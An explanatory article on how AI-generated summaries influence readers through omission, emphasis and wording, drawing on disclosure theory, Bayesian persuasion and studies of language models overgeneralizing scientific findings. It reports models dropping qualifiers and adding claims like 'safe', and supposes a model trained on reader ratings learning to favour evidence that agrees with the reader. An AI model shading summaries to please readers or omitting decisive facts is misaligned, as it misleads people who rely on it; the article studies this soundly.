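# AI summaries as a hidden influence on human judgment: what they leave out, what they stress, and whether readers still weigh the evidence

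## What does an AI system decide when it summarizes?

An AI summary is a short text that a computer program produces from one or more longer texts or recordings, so that people can get the main points without going through the originals. Search engines show these summaries above their results, chatbots give them in answer to questions about the news, and research tools assemble them into reports. In hospitals and clinics, programs called "ambient scribes" listen to consultations and draft notes for patients' records. Many readers use these texts to judge something, such as whether a treatment is worth trying, whether a minister lied, or whether an email is urgent. Below, a *digest* is an AI summary presented to a reader who has to judge something, and its *source* is the document, recording or set of documents it stands in for.

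Six in ten US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people in February of that year. Pew asked whether people ever read them, so the figure does not show how often they do. Another 10% were not sure, which may mean that some readers do not notice when they are reading an AI summary. AI summaries are less widely used for news so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across its markets use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that about a third of those users ask for summaries.

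Digests are also starting to cover people's own correspondence. In his speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), announced a "Daily Brief" that draws on a person's inbox, calendar and tasks, and stressed that it sets priorities as well as summarizing. Any digest sets priorities to some degree, even if the company doesn't advertise it.

### Copied sentences and new ones

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Given a document and an instruction to summarize it, the model writes the summary by repeating that prediction, each time using the document and the words already written. This process does not require an intention to stress one point or play down another. When people say the system "decides" what to include, they mean only that the summary contains some things and not others, and that no human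 reader made the choice.

Older programs mostly produced *extractive* summaries, made up of sentences copied from the source. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes the usual method, in which the program labels each sentence of the document 1 for keep or 0 for drop, and the sentences labelled 1 become the summary. Language models normally write *abstractive* summaries, which put the content into new words. Hybrid systems extract key material first and then write from it.

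The survey prints both kinds of summary for a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk without a tether on top of a moving 400-foot observation wheel in Florida. The extractive summary consists of three sentences from the story, one of them about his walks between two Chicago skyscrapers without a net or harness. The abstractive summary reads more smoothly and includes a detail the extractive one lacks, that he would probably not stay up for the wheel's full 20-minute turn. The story ends with the death of his great-grandfather, Karl Wallenda, who fell in Puerto Rico. That is arguably the most useful sentence in the story for anyone wondering how dangerous this work is, but only a third summary, written by a human, includes the death. Copying sentences word for word keeps invented content out of a summary, but it can still leave out a sentence that mattered.

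### From the question to the finished text

An invented example makes the choices easier to see. Suppose that this is the whole of a drug-trial report:

> Eighty adults with migraine took part in a twelve-week trial, 40 on a new drug and 40 on a placebo. The drug group averaged two fewer migraine days a month than the placebo group. Among the half of participants who have aura (visual disturbances before the headache), those on the drug had four fewer days, while the other half of participants had no benefit. Six people on the drug fainted, and nobody on the placebo did. The drug's manufacturer paid for the trial.

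Five facts in the study bear on whether to take the drug: there is a benefit, the sample is small, only people with aura benefit, some people faint, and the manufacturer funded the study.

A summary starts from a question or an instruction. "Does the new drug work?" and "Is the new drug safe?" call for different sentences from the same report. Researchers call a summary that answers such a question query-focused. Readers usually do not see the standing instructions that the company behind the product has added, such as to keep answers brief or to sound encouraging.

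An AI system may also choose which sources to draw on before it condenses them, a step called *evidence curation*. An ambient scribe has no such choice, since the recording of the consultation is its only source. A search engine might draw on the trial report, the manufacturer's press release, a newspaper article or a patients' forum, and a digest of the press release could be perfectly accurate about that one source. Some people deliberately leave this choice to AI. Reuters Institute found that 35% of people who use chatbots for news do so partly to have stories from different outlets compiled for them. Readers can see the links a digest displays, but they would have to run their own search to learn what else was available.

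Once the source texts are chosen, the system decides which of their points to include in the summary. With an extractive program, one could print the list of ones and zeros that recorded which sentences it kept. A language model normally supplies no such list, and its ranking of what matters is not written down anywhere. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes to infer the ranking from the model's behaviour, by setting length limits for summaries and observing what the model omits. The method assumes that the model drops the least important information first.

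The ranking of details by importance may not be very stable. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two advanced models grade the same details from medical consultations by importance. Their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.662, but that comparison also changed the models and the set of details, so the increase cannot be attributed to the rubric alone.

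An *omission* is something in the source that bears on the reader's judgment but is left out of the summary. Leaving out the fainting would be an omission for almost any patient, while the length of the trial rarely matters enough to count. Only someone who knows the source can notice what is missing.

Order and length come next. All five facts of the trial report fit into two sentences, and they fit in more than one way:

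- "A new drug gave people who have migraine with aura four fewer migraine days a month than a placebo, though it did nothing for people without aura. Six of the 40 people on the drug fainted in the trial, which had 80 participants and the manufacturer's money behind it."
- "Six of the 40 people on a new migraine drug fainted in a trial of 80 people that the manufacturer paid for. The drug gave people with aura four fewer migraine days a month than a placebo and did nothing for the rest."

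*Reweighting* is giving points more or less prominence in a summary than they have in the source. Two summaries can both include every point from the source but order them differently, so that a hurried reader comes away from one thinking a treatment is promising and from the other thinking it is hazardous. Without the original's order and proportions to compare against, the reader can't tell that the emphasis has changed.

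Finally, the system decides how to word each point. "Six of the 40 people on the drug fainted" and "34 of the 40 people on the drug never fainted" carry the same information, but most people will find the second more reassuring. *Reframing* is changing the tone or wording of a point while keeping its factual content. It becomes an error when the original wording carried some of that content. Fox and colleagues give an example from notes written by human clinicians, in which "i think you've got a little contusion", said in the consultation, became a definite diagnosis in the note. A reader who has never seen the source may notice a loaded adjective but won't notice that an "I think" is missing.

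AI systems do not always work through these stages one after another. Some products search first and write afterwards, but within a single summary the model selects, orders and phrases the material at the same time, word by word. The division is still useful because researchers can measure the results separately. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, for example, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) count changes of sentiment separately from cases in which a model favours material from early in its input.

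### Four true digests of one report

A woman who has migraine without aura might wonder whether to ask her doctor about the new drug. She will read one digest of the trial report, not the report itself. Here are four digests she might get, with a plausible reaction to each.

| Digest | Facts it covers | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| "Adults with migraine who took a new drug had two fewer migraine days a month than adults who took a placebo. The trial lasted twelve weeks." | Benefit | Asks her doctor for the drug |
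| "Six of the 40 people who took a new migraine drug fainted, and nobody on the placebo did. The manufacturer paid for the trial." | Side effect, funder | Decides never to take it |
| "A trial of a new migraine drug had 80 participants, and the manufacturer paid for it. Those on the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than those on the placebo." | Sample, funder, benefit | Waits for a larger, independent trial |
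| "In a twelve-week trial, people who have migraine with aura had four fewer migraine days a month on a new drug than on a placebo. People without aura had no benefit." | Benefit, subgroup | Forgets about it for herself and recommends it to her brother, who has aura |

All four digests in the table score 100% on what researchers call *factual consistency*, the share of a digest's claims that its source supports. They differ in *coverage*, the share of the source's important points that appear in the digest. From top to bottom, they include one, two, three and two of the five facts.

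The first digest is the most harmful. After reading it, the woman asks for a drug that did nothing for people like her and made 15% of those who took it faint. The other digests can't be ranked correctly by coverage alone. The third has the most facts, but it leaves her waiting for further trials of a drug that, on the evidence already in the report, has no benefit for her. The fourth has fewer facts and answers her question, but it is inadequate for her brother, who most needs to know about the fainting. Which facts are important depends on the reader, and Zhang and colleagues include this in their definition of summarization, in which the shortened version is meant for a particular user and task. A program that writes one digest for everyone who types the same question has little information about which facts each reader needs.

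Every summary has to select, because the hundreds of facts in a real trial report won't fit into a few sentences, so selection is not a fault in itself. Human experts select too, and not always well. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. They concede that a concise note can legitimately leave out things that came up in the consultation. Anyone who criticizes a summary for an omission therefore has to name the missing point and explain why that particular reader needed it.

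### Why a false sentence is easier to catch than a missing one

Digests can also contain *fabrication*, statements that the source does not support. Suppose one of the digests above had put the number of participants at 800. Anyone with the report could look up the number, find 80 and reject the sentence. They would need no medical knowledge and would have to read only the relevant line, because they would already know from the digest which figure to check.

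*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can have full support in its source and still lack a qualification, quantity or condition that the meaning depended on, and that such an omission leaves an automatic checker no text to inspect. Both sentences of the digest that covers only the benefit pass any sentence-by-sentence check. To discover the fainting, someone has to go through the facts in the report and ask of each whether the digest contains it and whether it matters.

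Fox and colleagues tested how well language models detect omissions compared with added or altered content. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. A second language model, the "judge", then read the transcript and scored the notes. The researchers measured how often the flawed note scored below the sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

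Rewording the judge's instructions did not produce usable detection. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of the two versions still missed more than six in ten of the notes with omissions.

Automatic detectors of this kind still need a way to determine which facts to check for. The method of Karkehabadi and colleagues tests for one designated fact at a time and does not choose that fact. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) train their detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, so that it learns what a doctor would have kept.

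People who know the subject seem to catch omissions better than the machines do. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment with planted errors in which reviewing physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. For news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study with 22 public broadcasters, relied on professional journalists to judge whether chatbots' answers gave enough context. Both groups of reviewers were looking for faults and had the training to recognize them. Someone who reads a summary because she lacks the time to read the trial report, or couldn't follow it, is much less equipped to notice what was left out.

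## How can a summary made only of true statements mislead a careful reader?

A reader can confirm every sentence of a summary, reason correctly from those sentences, and still reach a conclusion that the source doesn't support. A small calculation shows how.

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a supplement shortens colds, so she gives the claim a probability of 50%. Ten independent studies have tested the claim. Each study has a 2/3 chance of supporting it if it is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false.

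The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1. A supporting study is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, so it doubles the odds, and an opposing study halves them. (This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence.)

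Five of the ten studies support the claim and five oppose it. Each supporting study doubles the odds that the claim is true and each opposing study halves them, so someone who reads all ten ends where she began, at 50%.

The reader has only a digest, which accurately describes three of the supporting studies and one of the opposing ones. If she treats these four as all the evidence, each supporting study doubles her odds, raising them from even to 8 to 1, and the opposing study halves them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

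A second reader sees the same digest but knows its *selection rule*, the pattern by which some evidence appears and the rest does not. The rule here is to report three supporting studies and one opposing study whenever the ten include that many. She therefore asks how often the rule would produce this digest if the claim were true, and how often if it were false:

1. The rule produces the digest unless the number of supporting studies is 0, 1, 2 or 10.
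2. If the claim is true, the probability of exactly *k* supporting studies is C(10, *k*) × 2^*k* / 3^10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* studies out of ten. For 0, 1, 2 and 10 this comes to (1 + 20 + 180 + 1,024) / 59,049, or 2.1%. The digest therefore appears 97.9% of the time.
3. If the claim is false, 2^(10−*k*) replaces 2^*k*, and the same four cases come to (1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520 + 1) / 59,049, or 29.9%. The digest appears 70.1% of the time.
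4. Her odds move from 1 to 97.9 / 70.1, which is about 1.4. Odds of 1.4 to 1 are a probability of 58%.

The digest would usually appear whether the claim was true or false, so she learns little from seeing it. Her 58% is above the 50% that the full record supports, because she can't know that the studies split five to five, but it is the right figure given what she knows. Of all the claims for which this rule would produce such a digest, 58% are true, and the first reader would give each of them an 80% chance of being true.

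A longer record makes the digest even less informative. With 20 studies and the same rule, the first reader would still say 80%, but the second should move only to 50.4%, because 20 studies will nearly always include three that support the claim.

There was nothing wrong with the first reader's arithmetic. Her answer would have been correct if somebody had drawn the four studies at random. The same digest supports quite different beliefs under different rules:

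| Selection rule | What a reader who knows the rule should believe |
|---|---|
| Three for and one against, whenever the ten studies include that many | 58% |
| Four studies at random | 80% |
| Four studies in the proportions of all ten, as nearly as possible | 96% |

Under the last rule, if three of the four studies shown support the claim, then seven or eight of all ten do, so the reader should be more confident than the four studies alone would make her. *Selection neglect* is judging from the evidence shown as if nothing had been left out. It can lead a reader to change her belief too much or too little.

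### When silence gives the answer away

A reader can handle a gap in the evidence by assuming the worst about it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion forces an interested party to reveal everything it knows. Economists call this result *unravelling*.

Suppose a company knows how its vacuum cleaner scored in a safety test. The score is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the company wants buyers to think it is high. It can publish the score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one. If every such company kept quiet, buyers would guess the average, 3, so a company with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. Once those companies publish, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, and buyers lower their guess to 2. Now a company with a 3 gains by publishing, so silence means a 1 or a 2 and the guess falls to 1.5.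 That gives a company with a 2 a reason to publish. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their score from their silence.

This works only if the company knows its score and buyers know that it does. Publishing must cost nothing, and buyers must be able to trust a published score. They must also know which way the company wants to push them, and actually conclude that silence means a bad score.

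The last condition matters even if only some buyers fail it. Suppose half of them ignore the silence and still guess 3, while the other half correctly guess 1.5. The average guess is 2.25, so a company with a 2 does better by staying silent, and the unravelling stops there. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can help such buyers. When interested parties want opposite things, each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide, so even people who take statements at face value may end up well informed.

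Digests plainly don't meet the condition that including more information has no downside, because their space is limited. Six missing studies are therefore no sign that somebody had something to hide. A reader who assumed the worst about every omission would have to distrust every summary, including the good ones.

### A prosecutor who never lies

Even a reader who knows exactly how the facts were selected can end up doing what someone else wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must report the result of his investigation honestly, but he can choose what kind of investigation to run.

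Among 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all, since each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With a perfect investigation, she would convict only the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that only half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so she puts each one's chance of guilt at 50%, and the model assumes that she convicts at 50%. (If the prosecutor included slightly fewer innocent people, she would have a positive reason to convict.) She therefore convicts 60 defendants, though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

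Nobody has deceived the judge, and all her probabilities are correct. But she decides rightly in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation has benefited only the prosecutor.

A digest could work the same way if it followed a fixed rule of calling every strong trial "promising", along with as many weak ones as it could without deterring readers who knew the rule. Those readers would still try the treatment, but on average they would do no better than if they had read nothing.

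Kamenica (2019) assumes in his account of Bayesian persuasion that people know how their information was produced. Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, also limits the theory to people who understand the speaker's strategy. Without that knowledge, the judge would be worse off. If she mistook the investigation for a perfect one, she would convict the same 60 people and feel certain that each was guilty. She would still convict them if the court required a probability of guilt far above 50%.

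### Real results, selectively shared

In 1954 a committee set up by US tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test how much this strategy can achieve without false research.

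In the model, scientists compare an established treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They run small studies, share the results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no studies and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only results that favour the old treatment. Under many settings of the model, the scientists become more than 99% confident in the better treatment while the policy makers become nearly certain of the worse one. Nobody in this version falsifies a result or withholds one from publication.

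The propagandist depends on studies that get the wrong result by chance, which small studies often do. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with ten patients will show it working in fewer than half of the patients. With 100 patients the figure is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. In the simulations, larger studies left the propagandist with almost nothing to share. Policy makers also did better when they listened to more of the scientists. They often did worse when the field gained scientists but each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more studies to choose from.

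A propagandist who funds research can produce misleading evidence without falsifying any results. Weatherall and colleagues consider one with a budget for 1,000 observations. A single study of that size would almost certainly favour the better treatment. If the propagandist instead runs 1,000 studies of one patient each and publishes only the failures, he has about 450 true reports in which the treatment did not work.

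Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. Like the reader who reached 80%, they are rational in that they give each result its proper weight, but they never ask why it reached them. A policy maker who knew what the propagandist was doing would discount his material heavily. The main version of the model also lets policy makers count a result twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. Preventing this weakened the propagandist, but the overall pattern remained.

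In the version most relevant to AI, there is no propagandist, and a journalist supplies all the policy makers' information. The journalist tries to be fair by sharing one result for each side in every round, but this slows the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment. For example, if nine of the ten studies of the supplement supported the claim and one opposed it, the full record would justify a probability of 99.6%, but a digest with one study from each side would leave the reader at 50%. A summarizer that always gives both sides equal space can therefore mislead people even if it favors neither side.

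### Do people allow for evidence they cannot see?

The second reader in the ten-study example knew the selection rule, so she took it into account. Many real people don't do this, even when someone has explained the rule to them. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this at the University of Bonn by paying people for accurate estimates.

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could begin.

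In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. By the rule, the two missing numbers had to be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. The 74 participants who faced this task gave an average answer of 119. A control group of 38, who saw the same four numbers and a 70 for each missing one, averaged 110.

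Enke scored every answer on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Across all tasks, missing numbers raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6. This increase partly reflects a split among participants. Just over half used a consistent method, and 87% of those either got the estimate exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely.

Enke concludes that for many people the unseen evidence never comes to mind, and that it is less likely to when they are busy with what is in front of them. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since almost 80% of participants knew what numbers above or below 100 would average when Enke asked them directly. Neglect was about as common when the computer chose the hidden numbers at random, so participants had no bias to correct and only had to remember that more numbers existed. A one-line hint to pay attention to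 the numbers not shown lowered the average neglect score from 0.50 to 0.30. Making the visible numbers harder to average raised neglect, even though the missing numbers were no harder to work out.

This should worry anyone who reads summaries of difficult material, though averaging numbers on a screen is very different from judging a medical claim. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found the same bias in a task closer to ordinary life. People in their investment game could learn from how others' investments had turned out, and they showed strong selection neglect.

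Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The vacuum cleaner company with a score of 2 likewise kept quiet because enough buyers would guess too high. An article on voluntary disclosure at VoxEU, a site where economists discuss policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

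It is less clear whether people learn from experience. Jin and colleagues found that people were not suspicious enough without repeated feedback, which suggests that feedback may help. But when Enke gave one group six extra tasks and told them the true average after each pair, they neglected the missing numbers as much as before. Readers of AI digests will seldom get even that much feedback, since nobody tells them afterwards what a digest left out. Experiments with actual readers of AI digests, covered in a later section, are a better guide to how much this matters in practice.

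### A summarizer that wants nothing

Unlike the vacuum cleaner company, the prosecutor and the propagandist, a language model that summarizes ten studies may have no stake in what the reader concludes. It is also possible that nobody has ever stated its rule for choosing what to include. Some of the theories above fit this case much better than others.

The ten-study calculation applies in full because it uses only the selection rule. The answer is 58% whether the rule comes from malice, a habit picked up in training or an instruction to be brief. The example of the fair-minded journalist applies for the same reason.

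Unravelling mostly does not apply to AI summaries. It works because a company that stays silent loses customers and so starts to disclose. A language model that leaves the fainting out of a summary of a drug trial loses nothing when a reader becomes suspicious, and her suspicion won't make it include the fainting next time. She also doesn't know which way the summary is skewed. Buyers can be sure that the company would hide a low score, but a model's omission might make the drug look better or worse than it is.

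Bayesian persuasion assumes that the prosecutor settles on a method before he knows the facts of the case. That assumption is odd for a prosecutor but natural for a company that writes standing instructions for an AI product, because those instructions will apply to documents that nobody at the company has read. If the company had an interest in readers' choices, it could play the prosecutor's role. But the judge knows the prosecutor's method, while readers of a digest usually don't know the company's. Even the company knows only part of the rule for selecting facts, because the model's ranking of them is unwritten.

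A model could also acquire a slant that nobody chose. If a company trained it on readers' ratings, and readers rated summaries higher when the summaries agreed with them, the model might learn to favour evidence for whatever the question seemed to assume. Enke's computer did much the same by design when it showed people the numbers on the side they had guessed.

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) considers language models as tools for a sender who does want something, and adds framing to the prosecutor's model. A framing is a message that the sender picks before knowing the facts and that changes the receiver's starting belief. In the paper's example, a clothing brand frames a whole line of products with one slogan, then sets discounts on individual items, which customers may take as a clue to quality. For an AI digest, a standing instruction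 to sound encouraging would be a framing in this sense. The wording "34 of the 40 people on the drug never fainted" would not be one if the system chose it only after seeing the result.

The prosecutor's case suggests how much framing could add. Suppose some choice of words raises the judge's starting belief from 30% to 40%, while the true share of guilty defendants stays at 30%. The prosecutor can now use an investigation that returns "guilty" for two-thirds of the innocent, and the judge will still arrive at 50% by applying Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong starting belief. She convicts about 77 defendants out of 100, and only 39% of those are guilty.

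Dütting and colleagues prove that framing is unreliable when the sender can't also adjust the evidence, because a tiny error about the receiver's belief can change the outcome completely. If the investigation stays the same but the judge starts from 29% instead of 30%, a "guilty" result raises the judge's belief to only 49%, and convictions fall from 60 to none. A prosecutor who could also adjust the investigation would have it return "guilty" for slightly fewer innocent people and still get about 59 convictions. The company behind an AI product may be in this stronger position, since it may be able to influence both a summary's tone and what it includes.

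They also tested the idea on the clothing brand, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The language models estimated how customers would perceive a slogan and searched for better ones, while a separate program calculated the best discounts. The search found promising combinations. The experiment shows that a sender could automate such a search, but not how real people would respond, because language models stood in for the customers.

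Ordinary readers of digests don't know the selection rule, a problem most of these models leave out, but they can still reason about which rules are likely. Suppose a reader of the supplement digest thinks it equally likely that the four studies are a random draw and that they follow the rule of three for and one against. Her belief in the claim should be 80% if the draw was random and 58% if the slanted rule was used. A random draw produces this mix only about 25% of the time, while the slanted rule produces it 84% of the time, so seeing the mix raises the probability of the slanted rule from 50% to 77%. Her belief in the claim should therefore be 63%, lower than the 69% she would get by averaging the two figures equally. The result depends on how likely she thought a slanted rule was before she saw the digest, and to estimate that she needs measurements of what language models actually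 leave out.

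## What do language models leave out?

To measure a summary's factual consistency, researchers split it into single claims and look for each one in the source. To measure coverage, they list the source's important points and check which ones appear in the summary.

The two scores can be far apart. One of the digests of the invented drug-trial report reads: "A trial of a new migraine drug had 80 participants, and the manufacturer paid for it. Those on the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than those on the placebo." It makes four claims: that the trial tested a new migraine drug, that 80 people took part, that the manufacturer paid, and that people on the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than people on the placebo. All four are in the report, so the digest's factual consistency is 100%. Checking in the other direction gives a lower score:

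| Important fact in the report | In the digest? |
|---|---|
| There is a benefit | Yes |
| The sample is small | Yes |
| The manufacturer funded the trial | Yes |
| Only people with aura benefit | No |
| Some people faint | No |

Three facts out of five make a coverage of 60%.

That 60% depends on which facts the grader lists and how much weight each one gets. A grader who also listed the length of the trial would have six facts, and the same digest would score 50%. One who gave the fainting three times the weight of any other fact would score it 3/7, or 43%. Factual consistency involves fewer such judgments, though it does depend on how finely the grader splits the text. One wrong number lowers the score by 25 points if the grader counts four claims in the digest, and by 10 points if the grader counts ten.

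### Why hallucination rates miss omissions

"Hallucination" is the usual word for fabrication by a language model. A hallucination rate is the share of a digest's claims or sentences that the source doesn't support, so it is 100% minus the factual consistency. Facts missing from the digest don't affect the rate. A digest that consisted only of "A trial of a new migraine drug had 80 participants" would have a hallucination rate of zero and a coverage of 20%. A developer could lower a model's rate by training it to write less, because it would leave out some claims that it would otherwise get wrong.

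Medical researchers report hallucination rates far more often than they examine how the errors could harm patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for studies of medical summarization, gives published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Some older automatic scores penalize missing content, but crudely. ROUGE, for example, counts how many words in a human-written summary also appear in the machine's. If the human wrote "six people on the drug fainted" and the machine wrote "nobody on the drug fainted", four of the six words would match. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) object that such scores measure surface similarity and fail to capture medical meaning.

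The remaining option is to have graders read both texts. People agree well when the criteria concern wording. In the study of overgeneralization described below, human coders scored between 0.79 and 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Importance is harder to grade, at least for models, which agreed only weakly in the experiments by Fox and colleagues. For now, a coverage figure is more trustworthy if people did the counting, and most useful if they also published their list of important points.

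### Findings without their limits

An omission can be only a few words long. A digest may keep a study's main finding and drop the words that limit it, such as "in adults over 60" or "for twelve weeks". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for this and compared 4,900 of their summaries with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening, which the migraine trial can illustrate:

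| Kind | Narrower claim | Broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: a statement about a whole category, with no "some" or "half" | Half of the participants had fewer migraine days on the drug. | The drug reduces migraine days. |
| Present tense | People with aura had fewer migraine days on the drug. | People with aura have fewer migraine days on the drug. |
| Action-guiding | People with aura benefited from the drug. | Doctors should offer the drug to people with aura. |

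The past tense matters because it ties a result to the people in the study. A recommendation goes further than a result, and the researchers may have decided that their evidence couldn't support one.

One paper on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3, a model from Meta, summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added the word "safe".

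Most of the summaries, 4,300 of them, were of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals. (An abstract is the short summary that scientists put at the top of a paper.) The other 600 were of full medical articles. The coders marked a text as "generalized" if its claims about results included at least one of the three kinds of broad statement. Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized in the original. The models' summaries of the same abstracts compare as follows:

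| Model | Generalized summaries out of 100, plain request | The same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| *Newer models, tested in March 2025* | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
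| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

The paper's best-known result is that the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages come from subtracting the 20 originals that generalized from the number of summaries that did. DeepSeek generalized in 46 summaries on a plain request, which is 26 more than 20, and LLaMA 3.3 in 93, which is 73 more. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted the summaries that made a broad claim when their own abstract had none, and for these three models the range was nearly the same, 29% to 73%.

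The most surprising results are in the last column of the table, where the prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies". Across all the models, this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a generalized summary (an odds ratio of 1.90), although the count fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they haven't tested this explanation. The models may also not have been trained to treat a change from "had" to "have" as an inaccuracy. A prompt to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

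Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, did make a difference. At zero, the least random setting, the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat products don't let users change the temperature.

Newer models did worse overall. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 had about 2.6 times the original abstracts' odds of being generalized, compared with 9 times for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for LLaMA 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee hypothesize that training may be responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident and widely applicable ones. The trend has exceptions. When simply asked for a summary, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 produced fewer generalized ones than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

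Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the originals. This recommendation deserves some caution, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries, twice the number in the original abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. Of the two, the paper counts only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different from the originals, though their totals differ by one summary.

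The study also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service that condenses research for doctors. The experts' summaries didn't generalize significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper's abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The results also varied widely between models. The paper's regression coefficients correspond to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

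The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* write for other doctors and have little reason to exaggerate. A university press office might exaggerate more, and Peters and Chin-Yee say their comparison doesn't extend to press offices.

### Is a generic statement just shorthand?

One could argue that most of these broad claims do no harm. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is short and clear, and a sensible reader may take it to mean "on average, in people like those in the trials". If readers supply the missing limits, a summary loses nothing by dropping them. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that generic statements can make science more accessible and that people want to know what a result means for them now. They also judged the summaries against the wording of the originals, without asking whether the evidence would have justified a broader claim.

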